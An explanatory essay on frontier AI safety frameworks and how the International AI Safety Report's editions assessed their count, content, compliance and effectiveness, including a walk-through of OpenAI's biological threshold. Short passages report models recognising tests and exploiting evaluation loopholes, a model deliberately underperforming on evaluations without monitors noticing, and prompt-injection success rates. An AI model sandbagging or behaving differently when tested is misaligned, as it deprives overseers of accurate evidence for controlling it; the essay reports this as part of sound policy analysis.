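# Company frontier safety frameworks as surveyed by the International AI Safety Report

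## The International AI Safety Report and company safety frameworks

A Frontier AI Safety Framework is a document in which an AI company publishes its plan for testing its most capable models and for responding if one reaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one. Most of their content is voluntary. The companies choose which risks to cover, which levels of ability count as dangerous, and what to do when a model reaches one.

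The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. Company safety frameworks are part of risk management. The report has tracked their spread, but it cautions that outsiders can establish little about whether companies follow them or whether they work.

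### How the report is made

The project goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. The UK government, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, to chair the work. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) provides the secretariat, together with staff at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Five documents matter here:

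- Interim report, May 2024: Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, to which 75 experts contributed.
- First edition, January 2025: Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, with 96 experts.
- First key update, October 2025: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, on new capabilities and what they imply for risk.
- Second key update, November 2025: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, on safeguards and risk management, frameworks included.
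- Second edition, February 2026: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with over 100 experts.

A key update is a short report published between full editions. Bengio introduced the format because the field moves too fast for one publication a year. The same problem now affects the second edition, which covers evidence from before December 2025 and so leaves out anything companies did with their frameworks in 2026. The United Nations has a separate scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

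Governments take part in Bengio's report through an Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the European Union and the UN each nominated a member for the interim report, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, joined them for the first edition. The number of countries fell to 29 for the second edition, according to the summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The missing country is the United States, which a Commerce Department official had represented on the earlier panels. Its absence is notable because most of the companies with frameworks are American.

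The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. In the second edition, for instance, Bengio and colleagues mention that researchers have argued for outside auditing of AI companies, but they do not urge any government to require it. They also include material relevant to whether the frameworks should become law, without taking a position.

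Companies and civil society groups also review the drafts. Of the twelve companies with frameworks, eight are listed as industry reviewers of the second edition: Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. All of these except OpenAI and Naver also reviewed the first. Amazon, Magic, NVIDIA and xAI are listed for neither edition. SaferAI, which has published criticism of the frameworks, is among the civil society reviewers, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led one of the chapters.

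The UK government states on its page for the first edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that neither industry nor governments influenced the content. This is hard to accept literally, because both comment on drafts and the writers adopt comments where they see fit. The more modest reading is that companies and officials could propose changes but not impose them. Bengio and colleagues name the reviewing companies in their acknowledgements but do not record what changes each one requested. To help readers judge dependence on industry, they use an asterisk in the second key update to mark every reference published by an AI company and every preprint with at least half its authors affiliated with a for-profit AI company. The companies' own frameworks carry this mark in the second edition.

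### If-then commitments

Much of a framework consists of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the company defines in advance. Citing Anthropic's framework, the International AI Safety Report gives the example of a developer committing to put in place stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

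Both halves of that sentence take work to carry out. To find out whether the "if" has come true, the company must test the model thoroughly enough to reveal everything it can do, because the company won't respond to a threshold crossing it hasn't noticed. Somebody must also decide what counts as meaningful help and what to compare it with, such as a novice using a search engine or a novice using last year's models. Test results are often unclear. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

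The measures on the "then" side block different routes to harm. Security is mainly meant to stop outsiders from stealing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the company's filters. Deployment controls limit what people can get out of the model through the company's own service, and monitoring is meant to detect users who get past those controls. All such measures are called mitigations, a term that covers anything that reduces risk, up to halting deployment or development.

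Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, explains the underlying logic in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025). A company first defines the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue without further protection. It then commits to adding that protection when the conditions arise or, if the protection looks insufficient, to stopping scaling and deployment of the model. Companies use capability as a proxy for risk throughout, which is attractive because it is easier to test what a model can do than to estimate the chance that somebody will use it to do harm. But the proxy is imperfect, because the same ability is presumably more dangerous in a model that anyone can download and modify than in one that sits behind filters on a company's servers.

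### The first frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has some stake in the kind of document it surveys. Anthropic piloted the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Pistillo treats these three as the first wave. The names vary, and later writers added others, such as "frontier safety policies" and "safety and security frameworks", but all three companies built their documents around capability levels and a planned response.

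Companies keep revising these frameworks. METR's *Published company policies*, an archive of the documents, lists version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy in September 2023, version 2.0 in October 2024, version 2.2 in May 2025 and version 3.0 in February 2026, followed by four more revisions. Bengio and colleagues describe version 2.2 in the second edition of their report, which was published in the same month that Anthropic replaced that version. Any claim that a company has kept or broken its framework has to specify the version.

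### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Anthropic had published its first policy eight months earlier, and only a few companies had frameworks by then. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all 16. Nine are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI), two are South Korean (Samsung Electronics and Naver), two are from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and one each is from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). Companies without a framework were to publish one by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

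Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. The official list, on the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained new names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported a significant increase in the number of Chinese companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers had already made separate voluntary safety commitments, including, as Pistillo notes, a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

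AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text. Under the first, companies assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, where appropriate, before and during training. Under the second, signatories undertake to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to check whether a model has passed one, and to monitor how close it is. They should take input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate. They should also explain how they arrived at the thresholds and give specific examples of situations they would regard as intolerable. A closing note lets them define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a threshold has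 been breached.

Under paragraph III, companies are to state how they will find and apply mitigations. Paragraph IV requires them to have explicit processes for when a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold. These include developing and deploying the model further only if the company assesses that the residual risk (the risk left after mitigation) would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can bring the risk below the threshold, the company promises to give up the model altogether, neither building it nor releasing it.

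The Seoul thresholds are thresholds of risk, whereas the early frameworks mostly use thresholds of capability. A model can exceed a capability threshold and remain below the Seoul threshold if the mitigations work. A company therefore does not have to stop solely because of a dangerous test result, but it does have to show, at least to itself, that it has brought the risk back down.

The weak point of the commitments is that each company sets its own risk threshold and assesses the residual risk against it, with no penalty and no outside judge. Under paragraph VI, signatories commit to adhere to the earlier paragraphs by assigning roles, responsibilities and resources internally. Paragraph VII calls for public transparency about implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies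 should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Paragraph VIII calls on them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks, their framework and their adherence to it, so a company could literally comply by saying that outsiders take no part.

Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish their reasons. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. A signatory with less capable models could argue that it has nothing to report yet.

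Bengio was already chairing the report when the companies signed, and the UK government quoted him in its announcement. He welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". He was speaking for himself, since the report makes no recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent its chair's views.

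### Adherence and effectiveness

Adherence is whether a company does what its framework says, and effectiveness is whether doing so reduces harm. The two are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

A company can adhere to its framework without the framework preventing harm. In the CBRN example, a company might test its model on schedule, find that the model has crossed the threshold, and switch on every promised safeguard, but a determined group could still get past the filters and obtain the help it wanted. A company could also break its commitment without causing harm in that instance, by skipping a promised test on a model that turns out to be too weak to help anyone build a CBRN weapon.

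Judging whether a company has followed its framework requires a text precise enough to compare with the company's conduct. Pistillo relays a complaint about OpenAI's first framework, which defined one threshold by "meaningfully improved assistance" with CBRN weapons. Reasonable observers could disagree about what that phrase means, and where they do, information about the company's conduct cannot settle whether it followed the framework.

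Effectiveness is even harder to assess, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the framework. A company might have added the same filters anyway, for commercial reasons or out of fear of lawsuits. The disasters that the frameworks address are also rare, so a year without one is little evidence that the safeguards worked. Researchers can more readily study individual parts of a framework, such as whether a test detects the ability it was designed to detect or how often attackers defeat a filter, but these results are only partial evidence of effectiveness.

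In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the frameworks' practical impact depends on how well and how fully companies implement them. This makes adherence one part of effectiveness, which seems right, since a framework that nobody follows prevents nothing. But following a weak framework closely would not prevent much either, and a company can improve its record of adherence by promising less.

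## What each edition of the report said about the frameworks

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., January 2025) gave company safety frameworks one row in a table of 26 risk management practices and a few scattered remarks about thresholds and testing. The second edition, published thirteen months later, gave them a subsection and a table covering twelve companies. Its cautions were also more specific. The first edition warned that AI risk management as a whole is immature, but only the second directly addressed whether companies comply with their own frameworks.

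### May 2024 and January 2025

Bengio released the interim report in time for the Seoul summit, so it could not cover the Seoul commitments. The highlights of its executive summary mention technical methods that developers can use and regulators can require, all of which have limitations, but do not mention company frameworks.

The first edition covers the frameworks in its chapter "Technical approaches to risk management", in a table row on if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues list these under risk mitigation, near safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. They describe if-then commitments as protocols for managing risk at different levels as models become more capable, and add that some companies use them as "responsible scaling policies or similar frameworks". They cite OpenAI's 2023 framework, Google DeepMind's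 2024 framework and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's. They do not say how many companies have a framework.

A search of the first edition for the later term, "Frontier AI Safety Framework", therefore finds little. The glossary has no entry for it, though it does define if-then commitments, broadly enough to include regulations. The table has a row for "risk management frameworks", but there the term means arrangements across a whole organisation that separate the people who own a risk from those who oversee and audit it.

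The fullest passage covers capability thresholds, which the International AI Safety Report describes as voluntary and increasingly common. Its example is an earlier version of Anthropic's commitment on CBRN weapons, which applied once a model could significantly help people who had basic scientific training. The report warns that testing for capabilities is not a full risk assessment.

The International AI Safety Report mentions two alternatives to capability thresholds. A risk threshold requires a direct estimate of how much risk a model poses. A compute threshold depends on how much computation was used to train the model, which is easy to measure and known long before any harm occurs, but the report calls it an unreliable proxy. The closer a threshold is to the harm people care about, the harder it seems to be to tell whether a model has crossed it. Capability thresholds fall between the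 two, which may be why companies chose them.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that frameworks might help with what they call an evidence dilemma for policymakers. If policymakers act before the evidence of a risk is good, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait, the harm may come first. Companies and governments were developing risk management frameworks that "may reduce this dilemma". Some of these trigger mitigations when new evidence of risk appears, while others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

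A trigger lets a company carry on until somebody finds evidence of danger, whereas a requirement to show safety makes it hold the model back until it has evidence that release is acceptable. An if-then commitment is a trigger, so it helps with the dilemma only if the company's tests find the danger in time.

The first edition describes an "evaluation gap", in which existing safety evaluations were not thorough enough to meet the commitments that companies had already made. Testers mostly carried out spot checks, trying a model in a limited set of situations. Users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release. Some companies gave outside evaluators only several days with a new model before launch. Evaluators also need a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because otherwise they may mistake a refusal for an inability.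 Companies provided such versions only sometimes.

The evaluation gap is a problem of effectiveness, since a company could run every test it had promised and still miss the ability it was looking for. The first edition also gives a reason to worry about adherence, although it presents this as a general point about the market. Training a leading model is expensive (it estimates $40 million for GPT-4), while answering one more query costs a few cents. A company that gets ahead can therefore capture a large market share quickly, so companies have an incentive to test less thoroughly if that helps them get ahead. The first edition concludes that developers may find it hard to commit to strict safety standards on their own.

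On the other side, the report acknowledges that releasing a risky model could damage a company's reputation and its users' trust. It also concedes that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market, so the argument rests on economic theory and on other industries, such as early commercial aviation. A joint promise like the Seoul commitments should ease the problem somewhat, because rivals accept the same burden, but presumably only if each company can see whether the others are keeping their word.

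Bengio and colleagues end their overview of risk management with their broadest caution, that most of the efforts they have described "are not yet validated, standardised, or widely used". The caution applies to all the practices in the overview, from audits to whistleblower protection, rather than to frameworks in particular. They identify the main evidence gaps as the size of the risks and how far the various mechanisms can reduce them in the real world, but do not list whether companies keep their commitments.

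### The second key update, November 2025

In the second key update, Bengio and colleagues give the frameworks their own heading, "At least 12 AI companies have adopted Frontier AI Safety Frameworks". They define the frameworks as policies describing how companies plan to test, monitor and control their most capable models before deployment. In a footnote, they list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

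The heading is in a chapter on institutional approaches, separate from the chapter on technical safeguards. A framework can require a filter or a test, but it is mainly a plan for how an organisation will make decisions and does not itself make the filter work, so the frameworks fit better in this chapter than in the first edition's list of techniques.

One of the update's two main criticisms is that many of the measures are voluntary. The update sees some benefit in this, since companies can adapt voluntary measures as the technology changes, but it cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently.

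The other, more technical criticism is that companies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, linking capabilities to that level of risk, and choosing mitigations to match. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company would accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, and that a model at the capability threshold would create a one-in-ten-thousand chance without safeguards. The safeguards would then have to reduce the risk by a factor of 100. The company can't calculate that factor without estimating both the acceptable risk and the risk without safeguards, and it can't tell whether its safeguards are sufficient without some measure of how much they reduce the risk.

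According to Bengio and colleagues, many frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities to their possible real-world effects. The company's view of acceptable risk is then implicit in its chosen response. If it plans to restrict access at one level of ability and delay deployment at another, a reader can infer that it regards the second as worse, but not how much worse or on what evidence. Outsiders also find it difficult to dispute the company's judgement when it has not stated it.

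Other industries do state such judgements. In the first edition, Bengio and colleagues describe how some nuclear regulators require operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a fixed limit. They note that this approach lets a publicly accountable body decide what risk is acceptable, but that it is not yet typical for general-purpose AI because the probabilities are so hard to estimate. That difficulty helps explain why the companies' frameworks lack such numbers. A framework with precise probabilities might look more rigorous than the evidence could justify.

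The update treats the differences between frameworks as less of a problem and attributes them to the early stage of the field. Variety makes it harder to coordinate and set common standards, but it may also show over time which approaches work best. Learning this would require comparing results across companies, and the update gives reasons to doubt that anyone can. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their risk management under a G7 scheme found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. The update also cites research showing that leading firms with formal safety frameworks often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

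In the conclusion, Bengio and colleagues write that the number of companies with frameworks has more than doubled and that new technical methods exist. But they say "the overall effectiveness of these measures", which include filters and training methods as well as frameworks, remains uncertain. They attribute this to a shortage of shared metrics for judging how safeguards perform in practice, and they report significant disagreement about whether current approaches are appropriate or sufficient.

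There are figures on how well some of the technical measures work, but no comparable figure for a framework as a whole. One example is for defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker writes inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. The attack success rate that developers reported had fallen slightly over time, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. This is some evidence that the mitigations an if-then commitment calls for can fail, although it does not show how often the stronger protections against weapons misuse would fail.

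The update says it is too early to judge whether schemes set up by governments and international bodies, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, "will be effectively implemented or achieve their intended safety outcomes". That assessment does not cover the companies' documents, though the same may well be true of them.

### The second edition, February 2026

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues describe frameworks as plans to evaluate, monitor and control models "before and during deployment", where the update had only "before deployment". The new wording fits the documents better, since a promise of real-time monitoring makes sense only for a model already in use.

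A more consequential change is in how the report presents the safeguards that several developers added as a precaution in 2025. In the update, Bengio and colleagues cite these safeguards in the introduction as a sign that advancing capabilities had led to stronger risk management. In the second edition, they discuss the safeguards under the heading on if-then commitments and explain that test results near or possibly beyond a threshold prompted the companies to act, which in effect makes the safeguards an example of frameworks working as intended. All three references for the passage are marked with an asterisk as company publications, so the evidence that the thresholds prompted the safeguards comes from the companies themselves.

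This is the most favourable evidence in the edition, but the edition draws no strong conclusion from it. The next part of the discussion is headed "The effectiveness of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks is uncertain". It says that frameworks can serve as risk management tools under specific conditions and for risks with a credible pathway to harm, but that they may not be enough on their own. Some prominent risks, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual sexual imagery, receive less emphasis, and the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. They also do not fully align with international risk management standards.

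Bengio and colleagues write that external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks "so far remain limited", partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audits exist. This is their own judgement, and they cite no source for it. That is reasonable for a claim that something is largely missing, but readers cannot check how many assessments the team looked at. "Limited" leaves open the possibility that some had taken place.

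The newness of the frameworks should matter less over time. When the second edition came out, most were not much more than a year old, and by December 2026 those had been public for up to 23 months. But companies keep rewriting the frameworks, so an assessor cannot easily build a record of compliance with a single text.

Companies hold the test results and the details of their security, so more information will become public only if they disclose it. They have legitimate reasons to keep some of it private, since a full description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. Standardised audits would require agreement on what an auditor should check, and companies would have to give the auditor access. In the first edition, Bengio and colleagues warned that audits by third parties and regulators needed more resources, expertise and access than were available.

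The second edition again uses a study of earlier voluntary promises in place of direct evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. The study's results were uneven, which the second edition takes to suggest that compliance is likely to vary by company and by type of measure. This is a sensible guess, but companies may not keep to the frameworks in the same way as they did to the earlier promises. They wrote the frameworks themselves, in more detail than most earlier pledges, which might make them easier to keep or might create more ways to fall short.

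Bengio and colleagues discuss compliance under a heading about effectiveness and sometimes blur the two, but later in the section they list them as separate evidence gaps. On compliance, they list how far companies are meeting their voluntary commitments, what obstacles prevent full compliance, and how companies fit the frameworks into the rest of their risk management. On effectiveness, they list how far mitigations reduce risk in real-world conditions. The first edition included only the gap on effectiveness.

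The second edition uses the term "evaluation gap" again, but now to mean that a model's results in tests before deployment do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. It adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. For a framework, this is arguably worse than the gap described in January 2025. More staff, time and access would help with tests that are not thorough enough, but would not necessarily help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

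The executive summary also describes the evidence dilemma but does not suggest that frameworks may reduce it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, is more hopeful in his foreword, where he presents if-then commitments as one of several practical approaches to reducing serious failures. He too calls existing risk management frameworks immature. Ministers' forewords are not part of the scientific assessment, so his statement is not a finding that the commitments reduce failures.

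Overall, the International AI Safety Report describes the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations currently use, but says they "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability". "Enforceability" is a slightly puzzling word to use about voluntary measures. It may refer to how firmly each company binds itself, or to the few jurisdictions that had begun to turn some practices into law. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks. According to the report, it is too early to assess the effects of such laws in detail.

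### The count of twelve

The second key update and the second edition both use the number twelve, but not always for the same claim. In the update alone, Bengio and colleagues write that at least twelve companies "now have" frameworks, that twelve "reportedly have" them, and that at least twelve have "published or announced" them. The footnote naming the companies lists all twelve as having published frameworks, which is the firmest of these claims.

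According to the update, the number of companies with frameworks also more than doubled in 2025, and over half of the frameworks date from that year. With a total of twelve, these are the same claim, because each is true exactly when five or fewer companies had a framework before 2025.

The publication dates seem to support this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before 2025, and Magic, an American start-up, and Naver appear to have published theirs in 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA followed in 2025. The total therefore grew from five to twelve, a factor of 2.4. If one more of the twelve had been published before 2025, the number would have only doubled.

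The amount of growth also depends on the starting point, which the report gives in one place as "since early 2025". The Seoul deadline fell in February, so a count that began in March would presumably show much less growth. The doubling may reflect companies responding to a deadline more than a trend that continued through the year.

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues changed the wording to say, twice, that twelve companies "published or updated" their frameworks in 2025. The table in that edition lists the same twelve companies as the footnote in the update, so the total had not changed. Taken literally, though, the new wording means that all five companies with older frameworks revised them that year. Some clearly did. The edition lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated May 2025, and cites revisions at several developers, but it gives no version number for Magic or Naver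 and mentions no revision at either. It is safer to say that twelve companies had frameworks by the end of 2025, about seven of them for the first time that year.

The *Second key update* (2025), a short web summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that twelve companies published their own frameworks "in 2025". This overstates the number of new frameworks by about five and gives the impression that none existed before.

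All twelve companies that the update lists as having a framework had signed the Seoul commitments. The commitments had 20 signatories by then, so the twelve made up 60% of them. Six of the original 16 signatories are not among the twelve: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The update's count is "at least" twelve, so a company missing from the list may still have published a framework.

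The list also leaves out some developers of highly capable models. The second edition names DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as examples of language systems, but none of their developers is among the twelve. Bengio and colleagues mention the separate pledges by 17 Chinese companies, which they report were updated in 2025, but do not count these as frameworks. The growth from five to twelve therefore shows that more companies wrote frameworks, but not what share of the most capable models those frameworks covered.

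### The claim that commitments are "difficult to verify externally"

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also writes in its summary that implementation "can be mixed" and that the companies' commitments are "difficult to verify externally". This wording does not appear in the update, though readers might easily attribute it to the international report because the department presents it as a key finding of the update and Australia had a representative on the expert panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency.

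The nearest passages in the update are about related problems. Bengio and colleagues report that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently. This probably explains "mixed", but the study of those promises does not show that companies had implemented their frameworks unevenly. The update also reports that few organisations disclose their full methods and that evaluation reports leave out details, which makes them hard to interpret. The department seems justified in inferring from this that outsiders would struggle to verify the commitments, but the update does not state that conclusion.

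The second edition's passage on external assessments is better support for the idea that commitments are difficult to verify, but it too makes a slightly different claim. It says that assessments remain limited, which describes how much checking people have done rather than how hard the checking would be. Scarce information and the lack of standard audits support both claims. The recency of most frameworks explains only why few assessments exist, because a new commitment can be easy to verify. The department first published its page on 25 November 2025, before the second edition came out, and updated it on 1 June 2026.

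The department still counts two key updates since January 2025 on that updated page. No later edition or key update appears to have discussed the frameworks by December 2026, which would make the February text the report's most recent discussion of them.

| Edition | Count | Description | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, January 2025 | No count; cites documents from three companies | If-then commitments and voluntary capability thresholds | Most AI risk management efforts are not yet validated, standardised or widely used; tests are not thorough enough to meet company commitments |
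| Second key update, November 2025 | At least 12 companies "published or announced" frameworks, over half of them in 2025 | Plans to test, monitor and control the most capable models before deployment | Many measures are voluntary; clear methods for setting acceptable risk and matching mitigations to it are lacking; overall effectiveness is uncertain |
| Second edition, February 2026 | 12 companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025 | Plans to evaluate, monitor and control the most advanced models before and during deployment | Effectiveness is uncertain; external assessments of compliance are limited, partly because frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and standardised audits do not exist |

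## What the frameworks have in common

In the second key update, Bengio and colleagues list four common elements of the frameworks: evaluations that try to draw out a model's full ability, capability thresholds, security for the model weights, and mitigations ranging from access limits to a pause in development. The elements depend on each other. A test result means little without a threshold to compare it with, a threshold has no effect unless crossing it triggers a mitigation, and most mitigations stop working if someone steals the weights.

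### The four elements

To evaluate a model for dangerous abilities, a company gives it questions and tasks in fields such as biology and hacking. The difficult part is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The main techniques METR describes are extra training, both to stop the model refusing and to improve it at the relevant tasks, better prompts, tools such as web search, and more computation per answer. If the testers do less of this than a determined user would, the model looks safer than it is. Even careful elicitation goes out of date, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

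A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could do badly in evaluations on purpose without the monitors detecting it. This shows that the model can hide an ability when told to, but it doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted.

Companies normally set a threshold by starting from a threat model, a plausible route by which AI could lead to severe harm, and asking what ability a model would need to open up that route. For biological weapons, many companies have settled on roughly the same threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from an industry body, calls it "non-expert uplift", meaning that the model meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled people need to create a biological threat.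 In the passages that METR quotes from the frameworks, Anthropic's threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, Amazon's concerns people who are not experts in the subject, and G42's concerns someone with only introductory experience of biology.

If a company sets the threshold too high, the model can do harm before any extra protection is required. A threshold that is too low makes the company pay for safeguards and turn away legitimate users for little benefit, and the company will presumably be tempted to raise it. A threshold based on how much a model helps novices can also miss a model that helps only experts.

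Companies protect model weights mostly with ordinary computer security, strictly applied. They give few people access, use encryption, require strong authentication and monitor constantly. How much security they need depends on who might try to steal the weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy aimed to stop most attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own staff, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. That list does not include states that target Anthropic specifically. A company can't recall copied weights the way it can patch a filter after an attack, so a security failure is also hard to repair.

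Google DeepMind's framework recommends a high level of security, level 4, for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt this level. This is presumably because securing one company's model achieves little if an equally capable one is easy to steal elsewhere.

Mitigations include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, watching for suspicious accounts, and admitting only vetted users. If these are inadequate, the last resort is to stop deployment or development. METR distinguishes the two because they carry different risks. Releasing a model is dangerous if users can misuse it, while continuing to train it is dangerous if thieves could take the weights or if the model is learning to deceive its developer. G42's framework makes a similar distinction. The company must restrict deployment if it can't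 reach the necessary level of deployment mitigation, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't reach the necessary level of security.

### One biological threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is detailed enough for a reader to follow it from a threat to a decision. OpenAI was still applying this version's definitions in September 2026.

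**Threat model.** OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability if it meets five conditions: it could plausibly cause harm, tests can measure it, and the harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm is new if nobody could cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. Biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet all five conditions.

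OpenAI's biological category has two threat models. In one, terrorists without state backing use a known agent, and AI makes such attacks more likely and more frequent. In the other, someone creates a new agent that is as dangerous as the worst known ones and could kill millions. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves the threat models.

A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The baseline for comparison is a person with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological threat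 from start to finish without human intervention.

This is more precise than the wording Pistillo's sources complained about in OpenAI's first framework, since it specifies who receives the help, what they could make with it, and what to compare it with. "Meaningful" is still open to interpretation. The fixed comparison with 2021 matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with the previous one, a series of small improvements could add up to a lot of help for novices without any single model counting as meaningful help.

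**Evaluation.** OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, using its most capable settings and the best available supporting software. If it plans to release the weights, it should also test what further training could add, because anyone who downloads the model could train it further. The biological tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of an agent, and include questions about solving laboratory problems. They also check whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones and uses them as the indicator for the whole category, because biological threats are potentially more severe.

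Every covered model goes through automated tests, which are practical to repeat for frequent releases. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert testers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

**Early-warning margin.** A company that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold may have no safeguards ready when the proof arrives. OpenAI leaves some margin for this without setting a fixed numerical buffer. It chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are automated test scores suggesting that a model may have reached the real threshold. It treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross the threshold, before any formal finding.

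Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has a more explicit margin. It calls for comprehensive testing when a model is "notably more capable" than the last model tested that way. That can mean a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. This margin works only if dangerous abilities don't appear suddenly between tests.

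OpenAI's staff put the automated test results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend nothing more. The process could therefore end before any expert has looked closely at the model if the automated tests are badly chosen.

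A model that reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold needs strong security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For every plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI aims to support at least one of three claims: malicious users can't get the help they want, monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or nobody with access will use the model that way.

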